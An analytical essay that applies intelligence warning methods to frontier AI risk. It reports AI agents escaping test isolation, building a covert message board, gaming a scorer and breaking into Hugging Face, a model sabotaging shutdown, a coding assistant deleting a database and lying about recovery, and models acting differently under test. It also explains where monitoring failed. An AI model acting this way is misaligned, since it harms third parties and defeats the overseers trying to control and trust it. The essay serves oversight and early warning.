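# Lessons from intelligence analysis for AI-assisted early warning about frontier AI risks

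## What warning analysis is and what it could watch for in AI

Warning analysis is the work of telling a decision-maker, in time to act, that a specified danger is becoming more likely. It became a specialised job in the early Cold War, when the United States feared another surprise like the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Grabo (2002) set out the method in *Anticipating Surprise* after about twenty-five years of practising it as a US government analyst, mostly on the Soviet Union and its allies.

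Researchers have now proposed applying the method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems built on them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, adapts it to AI systems that slip out of human control. AI agents can also help with the analysis itself, by doing much of the reading that Grabo's colleagues did by hand. An agent is a model that takes many steps on its own, such as searching, opening pages, running code and writing a report.

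Warning is narrower than forecasting. A forecaster can take any question with a checkable answer, and a probability such as 4% may be an excellent answer. A warning analyst starts with a danger and someone who could act on it. A 4% chance of harm may justify an urgent call to that person if the harm is large enough and the last chance to prevent it is this month. Grabo insists that warning is always an assessment of probabilities, because nobody can prove in advance what other people will decide. She also holds that no warning exists until the policymaker knows he has received one.

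She also separates warning from daily news reporting. Signs of an attack sometimes become fewer in the last ten days or two weeks before it, once the preparations are finished. An analyst who reports only what is new may then conclude that the threat has faded, while one who rereads the past several months will see that nothing has been called off. People who investigate after the event have an easier task than either analyst, because they know what happened and can tell which of ten thousand items in the file mattered.

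### The intelligence cycle, and an agent that runs all of it

Intelligence services describe their work as a cycle, though the number of steps varies. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) gives a British version with four steps, the CIA's *The intelligence cycle* has five, and the US Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* has six. All three cover direction, collection, processing, analysis and delivery.

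Suppose a minister wants to know whether any company is close to automating its own AI research. Direction turns that concern into specific questions, starting from what the service already knows. Collection gathers information from sources ranging from job adverts to legally required reports. Processing translates, transcribes and sorts it. Analysis weighs all of it together to produce a judgment, and delivery gives that judgment to the minister. The six-step version adds evaluation, which runs throughout. Analysts request new collection to fill the gaps they notice, and a follow-up question from the minister restarts the cycle. Hughes and colleagues point out that the stages can all run at once.

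Traditionally, one person or agency collects intelligence and another analyses it. In the British system, the intelligence agencies collect it and bodies such as the Joint Intelligence Organisation analyse it. Because the analyst did not recruit the source, they have less reason to defend it, and they also see what other collectors brought in. But the two roles have always overlapped. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an essay by practitioners who are building an AI-based analysis team, argues that deciding which information to credit is already analysis, and that collectors do this constantly.

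A single AI agent given the minister's question might write some searches, open thirty of several hundred results, and draft a judgment, perhaps within twenty minutes. If it finds a gap, it can search again within a minute, where a ministry would need a formal request. But no second person has seen the raw material, the report doesn't show which pages the agent skipped, and the agent's early guess has shaped every later search. A reader of the finished report can't tell whether an error came from choosing bad sources or from misjudging good ones. Hughes and colleagues assume that AI is used in collection or processing and that a separate assessment team then adds the caveats. An agent that does everything in one run bypasses that team unless somebody deliberately adds it back.

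As a partial remedy, the Cipher Brief essay proposes that every item carry its source, the step that surfaced it and each decision made about it. The essay leaves judgment to people because, it argues, a model's account of its own reasoning isn't a reliable record of how it reached its conclusion. If that is right, a log of the pages an agent opened is more useful than its answer for checking later what it relied on. The essay concedes that its approach has no long track record yet.

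### Indicators, signals and errors

An indicator is an observable event that is more likely if the danger is developing than if it is not. For the minister's question, one indicator would be a sharp rise in the share of experiments that agents run without human help. A press release that calls a new model revolutionary would not qualify, because companies issue those whether or not the danger is developing. One way to measure an indicator's strength is to divide the probability of seeing the event if the danger is developing by the probability of seeing it if it isn't. A ratio of 1 means the event provides no information about the danger.

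Grabo distinguishes an indicator, a step that analysts list because it might happen, from an indication, which is evidence that it has happened. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply this distinction to AI. They list "deception" as an indicator, and they cite as an indication a 2025 case in which a coding assistant deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, created over 4,000 fake user records, and falsely told its users that they could not restore the data. Their standard is looser than the ratio test, because they also count a study that found security flaws in about 12 percent of the AI-written code it examined. Such flaws would be that common whether or not people were about to lose control of an AI system.

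Military planners have the same trouble, despite having far more experience. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, describes a meeting at which officers each proposed an unmistakable indicator of approaching war. They argued over one another's definitions for more than 90 minutes, and the argument grew increasingly bitter.

Signal is information that points to a coming event, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading information around it. If a model is about to become dangerously good at hacking, the signal might be one engineer's remark about a strange test result, and the noise might be a thousand posts that day about benchmark scores. It is usually hard to tell signal from noise until after the event.

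A miss is a danger that came without a warning. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, describes an extreme case in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before officials know it exists. A false alarm is a warning about a danger that isn't there. For example, a warning service might report a leap in a model's hacking ability, when in fact test answers had leaked into the model's training data. Many cases are neither, because a warning can be right about the danger but wrong about when it will arrive. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) argues against classifying warnings simply as successes or failures.

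A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The deleted database roughly fits this definition. It harmed only the company concerned, but an assistant that behaved the same way with access to hospital records could have done much more serious harm. Serious AI accidents are still few, so much of the available evidence comes from near misses. The Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* calls for a US government council that would meet weekly to examine them.

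### Five dangers to watch

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts the risks of frontier AI into five broad areas, from crime to human extinction. A warning service needs narrower targets, each linked to a decision that someone could make in response.

The first thing to watch for is dangerous capabilities, because they can exist before anyone has used them. Developers already test for some of them. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind promises "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold" that is triggered if a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. This builds lead time into the indicator, as a warning analyst would want. The review still gave the company only half marks for monitoring, because the company tracks no signs of risk other than capabilities.

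Misuse is the AI danger most like those that intelligence agencies traditionally watch for, since it involves people with hostile plans. In June 2026, agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned about AI models capable of advanced hacking: "The timeline is not years, it is months." According to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*, the statement cited no secret sources, and much of its reasoning matched what outside experts had been saying publicly for months. This is encouraging for a warning service that works from open sources.

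Agents can also act outside their instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026). Barry (2026) says in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and benchmarks had led the research group Epoch AI to think such a break-in was possible. Besides deception, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues would watch for scheming, manipulation, resistance to shutdown, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal that nobody intended, and gradual drift in behaviour.

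Model theft can mean copying a model's files or "distillation", in which a rival trains a cheaper system on a stronger one's outputs. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security firm Xint found a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move records of a model's reasoning to other models, which could make distillation cheaper.

The last danger is a sudden acceleration of AI research, as AI systems take over the work of building their successors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that the field lacks real-time indicators of rapid capability gains. It proposes several, including the number and length of experiments that agents run, the share of code they write and the kinds of problem that staff delegate to them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes further metrics and divides the work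 of developing them among companies, governments and independent researchers. Companies use these systems internally first, so much of the data will exist only inside the companies, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) observes. This is probably the hardest of the five dangers to see from outside, because it can happen without a victim or a product launch.

### How far the comparison with intelligence work goes

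Secrecy and scattered evidence make warning difficult in AI, as they do in intelligence. In 1962 American analysts noticed a series of oddities in Soviet behaviour, but one group followed the Soviet Union and Berlin while another followed Latin America, and they worked largely apart almost until the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba that October. Grabo reports that analysts saw only in retrospect that the Soviet Union had probably timed its September announcement of an extraordinary military alert to the arrival of the first missiles. In AI, one office might follow chip exports, another cyberattacks and a third model evaluations, and they could miss connections in the same way. An AI agent that reads all three offices' files could help a good deal. The events are also rare in both fields, so analysts get little practice with real cases.

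The comparison weakens because an AI company is not an enemy state. Grabo defines an indicator as a step that an adversary may take in preparing for hostilities. An AI company has commercial reasons to hide some things and exaggerate others, but a government can require it by law to disclose information, which was impossible with the Soviet general staff. *The Closing Window* recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, with protection for whistleblowers.

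A deeper difference is that some dangerous AI behaviour has no plan behind it. An army has to call up reservists and move fuel weeks before it attacks, and it does so because someone gave an order. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained an agent on a video game where the coin always lay at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned the wrong goal, and nobody had made a decision that a spy could have discovered. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add that AI may fail in ways nobody has thought to list, and faster than people can respond.

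However, analysts can experiment on an AI model, which they cannot do with a foreign leader. The research group Palisade ran one shutdown test 100 times on OpenAI's o3 model, and the model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the runs. Such experiments are less informative if models behave differently when they detect a test, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite evidence that some do.

Finally, analysts of frontier AI have only a few years of incidents to study, whereas Grabo could draw on the Second World War and decades of Cold War crises. Developers also replace their models so quickly that last year's base rate (how often the event happens in comparable cases) describes systems that few people still use.

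### What AI has contributed to warning so far

The main study of AI as a tool for strategic warning, *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), is about wars and coups and predates most of today's AI agents. Its authors wrote it for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They reviewed the literature and interviewed officials, academics and companies, mostly in late 2024. They found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. Some models scored countries for instability years ahead, but the report acknowledges that policymakers can see without a model that Denmark looks stable and Niger does not.

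Balakrishnan and colleagues see two obstacles to predicting rare political events. The first is a lack of data. Weather forecasters can learn about cyclones from ordinary storms, but rare political events have no everyday version to learn from, and records of past conflicts are patchy. The second is that events can depend on individual decisions, such as that of the fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. They therefore recommend AI for two more modest jobs: tracking risk indicators across more data than people can read, and mapping possible outcomes immediately after a shock. AI could then track the conditions that make a crisis possible without predicting when one will start. They say human analysts should treat its outputs as data points rather than finished intelligence. They propose building shared data first, then a set of separate models whose results analysts compare,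 and only then a single large simulation. The British officials whom Hughes and colleagues studied similarly trusted AI more to identify events than to explain their causes.

The verdict on capability is now the most out of date. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, rates current systems as comparable to strong human forecasters. The data problem has changed much less. Balakrishnan and colleagues expected better data to matter more than better models, and a better model can't recover events that nobody recorded. They also suggest checking whether a system would have foreseen Pearl Harbor from what analysts knew at the time. Modern language models are trained on accounts of the attack, so this check needs a model whose training text stops before it, an approach that Forethought also recommends for testing forecasting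 methods.

Forethought also hopes for automated open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information. A user would click on any reported action, such as a company's sudden change of safety policy, and get about a page on the likely incentives behind it and what it suggests about facts not yet public. The tool would need a database of facts and earlier inferences about organisations and people, an engine that relates each news story to that database, and a summariser. Forethought suggests starting with one field, perhaps frontier technology, and says that even three possible explanations of an action, with the evidence for each, would improve on news coverage that ignores incentives.

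Forethought acknowledges that the tool could spread false confidence, because plausible theories are easy to produce and public information often can't settle which is correct. Both schemers and citizens could use it. The facts are often best hidden in the cases where such analysis would be most valuable. Forethought's best guess is that the tool would still do more good than harm, but it isn't confident, partly because people would have a new reason to choose carefully what they reveal if automated tools were studying them.

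## Learning from missed warnings: Pearl Harbor, 11 September and the Hugging Face breach

To judge fairly the people who missed a warning, an investigator has to establish, for each date, what each of them knew, what else they were looking at, and what they could have done. If one office knew something in May that another office needed in July, the investigator should record only the first office as knowing it. Information first discovered during the inquiry doesn't count as a missed warning, because nobody had it at the time.

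This takes discipline, because knowing the outcome changes how people read the evidence, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) using an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. He listed four possible endings and told different groups of readers that different ones had happened. When he asked how likely each ending would have looked beforehand, readers gave a higher probability to the one they had been told, and they treated the details that fitted it as relevant. In a companion study with Ruth Beyth, people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving the events that happened a higher probability than they actually had.

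Fischhoff also found that telling people about the bias did little to reduce it. It probably helps more to write the log before reaching a verdict and to include the dull and misleading material that competed for attention.

### Pearl Harbor: signals lost in noise

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter examined the missed warnings of the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941, working largely from the published records of the congressional inquiry. American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages. On 24 September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the harbour into five areas and report which ships lay in each. The Army had a translation by 9 October. The message now looks like preparation for an air raid, but at the time Japanese consulates were also reporting on ships at other ports, including Manila, Panama and Seattle, and officers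 in Washington attributed the new request to Japanese thoroughness or a wish for shorter telegrams.

On 27 November the Navy Department sent a "war warning" to Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet in Hawaii. It named the Philippines, the Thai coast and Borneo as likely targets. The Army's commander in Hawaii, General Walter Short, received a separate alert that day and prepared for sabotage, so he had aircraft parked close together where guards could watch them. In the first days of December naval intelligence lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers. It had lost them before, and had concluded each time that they were in home waters. On the morning of the attack, radar operators on Oahu saw a large formation of aircraft approaching about fifty minutes before the first bombs fell. The duty officer knew that American bombers were due from California and told them not to worry.

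Nearly every signal had a sensible innocent explanation. Some of what Wohlstetter calls noise was also true. Japan was about to invade Southeast Asia, and did so within hours of the raid on Hawaii. She concludes that the Americans had plenty of relevant information but had to find it among a mass of material that supported other expectations. Collecting more intelligence could have made this harder, since it would have brought in more of both.

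### 11 September: facts in separate offices

*The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) describes a different failure before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The relevant information was spread across agencies, and often across offices of the same agency. The CIA learned in January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member and later one of the hijackers, had a US visa. In March it learned that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It put neither man on a watchlist until late August 2001. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo suggesting that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August the FBI's Minneapolis office detained Zacarias Moussaoui, whose behaviour at a flight school had alarmed his instructors, but the office had not heard of the Phoenix memo.

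The log must also record what else these people were seeing. Many threat reports came in during the summer of 2001, and most pointed to targets abroad. At least one piece of the evidence reached the top of an agency but made no difference. George Tenet, the CIA's director, was briefed on Moussaoui in late August under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", and regarded it as the FBI's case.

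The 9/11 Commission listed ten moments when someone could have acted differently, but said it could not know whether doing so would have defeated the plot. Since Pearl Harbor, analysts had developed a routine for guarding against surprise attacks: they would imagine how an attack might come, list its telltale indicators, collect intelligence on those indicators, and build defences against the most dangerous possibilities. The commission's more useful finding was that there was little sign anyone had regularly applied this routine to al-Qaeda, and that the CIA's counterterrorism analysts had not studied how terrorists might use a hijacked aircraft as a weapon.

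Wohlstetter and the commission diagnosed problems whose remedies partly conflict. If facts sit in separate offices, the offices should share them. But sharing gives every office more to read, and an already overloaded analyst may then miss something that a less burdened colleague would have caught.

### Can anyone prevent such failures?

Richard Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), subtitled *Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable*, centres on this kind of trade-off. Betts argues that the worst failures have often come from leaders discounting warnings, and seldom from a lack of information. The evidence was ambiguous, and leaders interpreted it to fit their existing beliefs. Every reform that might help also has a drawback. If an official devil's advocate is appointed, the role becomes a ritual and everyone learns to ignore it. A service that warns more readily produces more false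 alarms, and its readers stop taking the warnings seriously. In May 1973 Israel made expensive preparations for an Egyptian attack that didn't come, and in October, when one did, its leaders hesitated until it was almost too late. Betts concludes that reform can reduce the number of failures somewhat, and that governments should also plan to survive being surprised.

Erik Dahl disputes the pessimism in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), partly because of the choice of cases behind it. A scholar who studies only disasters will find an ignored warning in nearly every file, and may conclude that people always ignore warnings or that ignoring the warning caused the disaster. Supporting either conclusion also requires studying the attacks that people stopped and the warnings that they ignored without harm.

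Dahl therefore compares failures with successes. Six months after Pearl Harbor, the US Navy won the battle of Midway because its codebreakers had worked out where the Japanese fleet would strike and roughly when, and because Admiral Chester Nimitz believed them over doubters in Washington. Before Pearl Harbor the Navy could read very little of the Japanese naval code, so on Dahl's account there was no specific warning to be lost in the noise. He argues that general warnings that war is near are common and rarely prompt anyone to act, and that attacks fail when a warning is specific and leaders are receptive to it. He finds the same pattern in well over a hundred terrorist plots that the authorities stopped, mostly with the help of informants, tips and surveillance.

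Dahl has the better method, since he studies both failures and successes. But "receptive" is hard to measure before the event, and an analyst may call Nimitz receptive because he acted. Many of the foiled terrorist plots were also amateurish, and so easier to stop than a Japanese carrier force. The two men disagree less than their titles suggest. Betts says that some failures will always occur, which is compatible with Dahl's view that people could have prevented many particular ones. They differ on how often somebody can get specific evidence in time, with the resources the organisation is willing to commit. In an AI company that evidence may be unusually easy to get, because the agents' every action, and much of their reasoning, passes through the company's own computers.

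### The Hugging Face breach, date by date

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented missed warning in AI so far. OpenAI published a technical report in August with a minute-by-minute log of events. The agents behind the break-in were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but it let them fetch software packages from a shared internal store called Artifactory. Agents in earlier training runs had found that they could leave notes for one another in that store and misuse it to send requests to the internet.

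Most of the log comes from records that staff examined afterwards. The table separates what the agents did from what people at OpenAI knew on the day. The suggestions about what else they could have done are inferences from the log.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew | What they did, and could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write their first known stray file to the store | Nobody, as far as the log shows | No decision to make |
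| 8–13 May | Agents that lack files for their tasks try to reach the internet, then leave notes asking other agents for help | Nobody, as far as the log shows | No decision to make |
| Around 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and sees forbidden internet access | The log records no wider response. They could have searched the store for more notes and closed the route |
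| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the store, and a security tool flags a scan of the internal network | On-call responders trace the scan to ExploitGym and find the message board | They advise that the test need not stop. They could have stopped it |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the store | Responders find that an intruder has had administrator control | They take the store offline, cancel credentials and rebuild it |
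| 7 July | Cyber tests resume | The leaders in charge of the response do not grasp the message board's existence or importance | They could have waited, or monitored the agents' reasoning |
| 8–10 July | Agents regain internet access, build a new board and share 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials | Nobody, as far as the log shows | No decision to make |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody, as far as the log shows | No decision to make |
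| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack | OpenAI learns of the attack but not of its own role | It contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | Agents take over part of OpenAI's research systems | A security tool raises an alert | Responders begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Both companies see that their investigations match | OpenAI blocks the test from running |

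Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that agents also hijacked users' accounts and probed the site for vulnerabilities in May, nearly two months before the main attack. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the activity of 26 May, which came from an unrelated research project, with the attack that Hugging Face disclosed. The log doesn't support a direct link between the two, although one is easy to assume in hindsight.

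By July the scale was much larger. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for the evaluation group METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They relied heavily on AI to read the records, and found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

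The lost weeks did more harm than a missed warning usually does, because the threat itself could get worse in that time. An American officer who misread a telegram did not make a Japanese carrier more dangerous, but OpenAI was still training the model that later led the attack while agents could use the message board and the internet. In some training tasks, agents earned rewards after getting round the restrictions, which taught the model to do it again. OpenAI's later review of one training run found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply as the run went on.

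### Were the reasoning monitors switched off?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can read that text for signs of trouble. News coverage correctly said that OpenAI had such monitors but was not using them here. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The company had used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents.

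OpenAI adds that the system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI says it used lessons from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the claim benefits from hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often the same system would have raised an alert over harmless runs.

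Somebody may have pointed out the gap beforehand. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had emailed executives to say that new models were not being monitored appropriately during tests. According to the newspaper, the executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Marcus thinks management should be replaced. However, the employees are anonymous, and their warning, as the newspaper describes it, was a general one about monitoring, the kind Dahl would expect leaders to set aside.

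### Three explanations

Wohlstetter would explain that the signals were lost in noise. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and Wijk and colleagues describe a dump of about 20 million files and folders from the part of the store that served as the main message board. The agents had used about 1.2 million of these to communicate, but most were encoded pieces of files and only about 63,000 were individual messages. No one could have found the plot by browsing. The noise may explain why the first stray file in April and the first notes in May went unseen. It doesn't explain the missed warning of 27 June, because a security tool had picked out suspicious activity and the responders followed it to the message board that same day or soon after.

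The commission's explanation, that nobody assembled the pieces, fits better. One team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. A month later, the on-call responders found the board again. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage didn't realize that the board existed or why it mattered. They treated the event as a break-in through a flaw in one piece of software and fixed that flaw.

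Other OpenAI staff also had relevant information. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes another internal model, built to work alone for long periods. Staff had told it to post some results only to Slack, the workplace messaging service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated test environment, then posted the results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI paused access to that model because of incidents like this one and restored limited access "several weeks" before the article, so the pause probably began no later than June. It is not known whether the people who studied that model spoke to those who handled the alert of 27 June.

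Some of the evidence was outside OpenAI. Hugging Face said in its disclosure of 16 July that the attacker was an AI agent system, but that it didn't know which model the system used (Willison, 2026). Yet its investigators had found the network name of OpenAI's own software store in their records. Once the two companies shared what they had found on 20 July, they saw the connection in less than a day.

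Even so, assembling the file would not have been enough. The responders on 27 June already knew two of the most important facts, that the agents were leaving messages for one another and that they were using the store to move through the network. After considering both, the responders advised that the test could continue. That points to the last explanation, a wrong assumption about what agents would do.

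We can only infer what they assumed, because OpenAI hasn't published their reasoning. They may have thought the alert had an innocent explanation, much as the radar echo over Oahu did, because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. The repairs of early July suggest a related assumption, that the danger was a hole in the software. If the real problem was a large number of persistent agents looking for holes, closing one would not help for long. The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. Even on 21 July, in its first public account, OpenAI wrote that its benchmarks run in a "highly isolated environment".

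The assumption had been reasonable not long before. OpenAI says that earlier models "would simply stop" when they met a restriction of this kind. But by the summer there were reasons to doubt the assumption. Barry mentions a case at Britain's AI Security Institute in which a model, given an impossible hacking task by mistake, attacked the evaluation system and set off a security alert. ExploitGym had many such tasks. Its 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Barry grants that the exact details of the break-in would still have been hard to predict.

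On the published evidence, the wrong assumption best explains the decision of 27 June, and the separation between teams best explains why nobody corrected it before 7 July. If the *New York Times* account is right, pressure to release models on time may have mattered as much as either, because it would have made the innocent explanation more welcome.

The case gives some support to both sides of the older debate. The June alert was specific about what the agents were doing and where, which is much of what Dahl asks for, and acting on it required only that someone stop a test. But people who had good evidence still chose to continue, as Betts would have predicted. Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in, because the model would have kept its learned behaviour and the next test would have given it the same impossible tasks. The delay would, however, have given someone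 time to ask why the agents were talking to one another.

### What nobody outside OpenAI knows

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report includes no reasoning from any employee. Outsiders therefore can't tell who heard about the message board from the team that saw it in May, or whether the responders in June knew that the team had seen it. OpenAI also hasn't said whether its reasoning monitors covered the training runs in which the message board first appeared. If they did, either the monitors or the people reading their alerts missed it, which would make it harder to share the company's confidence in the monitors.

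The outside investigation couldn't settle these questions because its agreed scope covered only 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier events in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's own investigation. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) object that the company whose model escaped decided who would investigate and what the investigators would see. They do credit OpenAI for inviting outside investigators.

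The most important missing number is how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. Suppose OpenAI's security tools flagged 300 hacking tests in the first half of 2026, and 299 of the flags were harmless. Then the responders' decision to continue the test had been right nearly every time before, and stopping at every flag would have meant about 300 interruptions, only one of them useful. If there were only four such flags, and two of them involved agents secretly exchanging messages, the decision to continue looks careless. The published log is equally consistent with both cases.

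OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its article published the same day says they "should have", a difference that readers can easily miss. "Could have" means only that an earlier response was possible. To justify "should have", OpenAI would need to give the missing false-alarm rate, or at least argue that a message board built by supposedly isolated agents was strange enough to justify stopping regardless of that rate. That argument is fairly good, since the responders had found a specific, unauthorised behaviour, and the network scan had only led them to it.

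Other companies' records would also help. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, notes that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. So the problem was not confined to one company. But these are again cases in which something went wrong, and companies have little reason to publish cases in which staff saw an odd alert, let the test run and turned out to be right.

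## Choosing what to watch and when to raise the alarm

The people who saw OpenAI's alert of 27 June had to work out on the spot what it meant. Warning analysts try to work most of this out in advance by writing down which events would matter and why. American intelligence agencies began doing this around 1948, listing steps the Soviet Union might take before starting a war. Grabo describes how they built these lists and what went wrong when people expected too much of them.

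### Building an indicator list

The analyst starts from the danger and works backwards to what has to happen first and which parts of that somebody could observe. "Mobilisation of manpower" is too broad to look for, so the analyst may list a dozen specific actions instead. Grabo's colleagues drew on logic and long precedent (any army must supply its troops and order them to attack), on the opponent's military doctrine, and on its behaviour in recent crises. She thought theory could not replace this last source. The Soviet preparations for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968 led analysts to refine their lists considerably.

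Even a huge mobilisation may involve only a small fraction of the indicators on a list, and collectors will see only some of those. Grabo would still keep an indicator that looks impossible to detect, because collectors sometimes get lucky. Analysts used to sort indicators into long-range, medium-range and short-range, but gave this up because the time between preparation and action varies. Some of the Soviet units that entered Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August 1968 had moved to the border in early May, whereas the preparations for crushing the Hungarian revolt in 1956 took a few days.

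Here is a short list of this kind for the danger that AI agents in a test will break into systems outside the test. It is meant to help decide whether to pause the test. To break out, an agent needs some reason to leave, a way out, and usually access that nobody gave it. The dates come from the Hugging Face case.

| Indicator | Who could observe it | When it appeared in 2026 | Possible harmless cause |
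|---|---|---|---|
| The test contains tasks that no model has solved | The developer, from past results | Before the test began | Useful tests contain hard tasks |
| Agents leave unexplained files in shared storage | The developer, by scanning the storage | 20 April, about 12 weeks before the break-in | Leftovers from failed runs |
| Agents keep trying to reach the internet | The developer, from network logs | 8–13 May, about two months before | Software looking for updates |
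| Agents use access rights that nobody gave them | The developer, from access logs | 26–27 June, about two weeks before | A badly configured account |
| Agents' written reasoning discusses getting round a restriction | The developer, using a second model as a monitor | More than a day before, by OpenAI's estimate for its later monitors | A hacking task that requires it |
| Another organisation reports an intrusion | Anyone, once it is public | 16 July, after the break-in | An unrelated attacker |

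These lead times come from a single case, and some of the spring activity may have had nothing to do with the July attack. Grabo similarly considered China's intervention in Korea invaluable to study but no sure guide to what a changed Chinese army would do next. AI models change much faster than armies. Unless the company shares its records, outsiders can reliably see only the last indicator on the list, and by the time it appears it is too late to prevent the break-in.

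Grabo wrote that ticking off items on a list has never produced a warning. She preferred a chronology, in which the analyst enters every odd event under the date it happened, not the date it was reported, without having to prove first that the events are connected. A chronology at OpenAI would have put the April file, the May internet requests and the June network scan on one page. It would also have included many irrelevant events, and critics of the method complained that it made unrelated events look connected.

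### How much to believe an alarm

Grabo estimated that things are normal about 95 percent of the time, so an analyst with no information could report every morning that all was quiet and usually be right. For the same reason, most alarms about a rare danger are false, even if the indicator is good.

Suppose agents try to break out in 1 test run in 500, and a monitor flags 90% of those runs but also 5% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 runs, it would flag 18 of the 20 dangerous runs and 499 of the 9,980 harmless ones. Only 18 of the 517 alarms, about 3.5%, would be correct.

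Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio, the measure of an indicator's strength described earlier, is 90% divided by 5% here, or 18. The odds before the alarm are 1 to 499, so afterwards they are 18 to 499, which is a probability of 18/517, or about 3.5%.

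An alarm from this monitor is useful even though more than 96 in 100 are false, because it raises the probability that a run is dangerous about seventeenfold. The absence of an alarm is also informative, since only about 1 in 4,700 unflagged runs is dangerous. Improvements to the monitor should start with false alarms, because cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share of correct alarms to about 15%, while catching all 20 dangerous runs would raise it to only 3.9%.

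Adding a second indicator helps more, provided it is independent of the first. Among harmless runs, and also among dangerous ones, those that set off the first indicator must be no more likely than others to set off the second. If the second indicator is as good as the first and both go off, the odds that the run is dangerous become 18 × 18 to 499, a probability of about 39%.

In practice the two indicators may share a cause. A harmless hacking exercise could easily set off both a network monitor and a reasoning monitor. Suppose that, among the runs the first indicator has flagged, the second goes off in half of the harmless ones and still in 90% of the dangerous ones. The second alarm then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, and the two alarms together bring the probability to about 6%. If the second indicator merely copies the first, the probability stays at 3.5%, just as several news reports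 repeating one original claim add no evidence beyond that claim.

### When a warning is worth its cost

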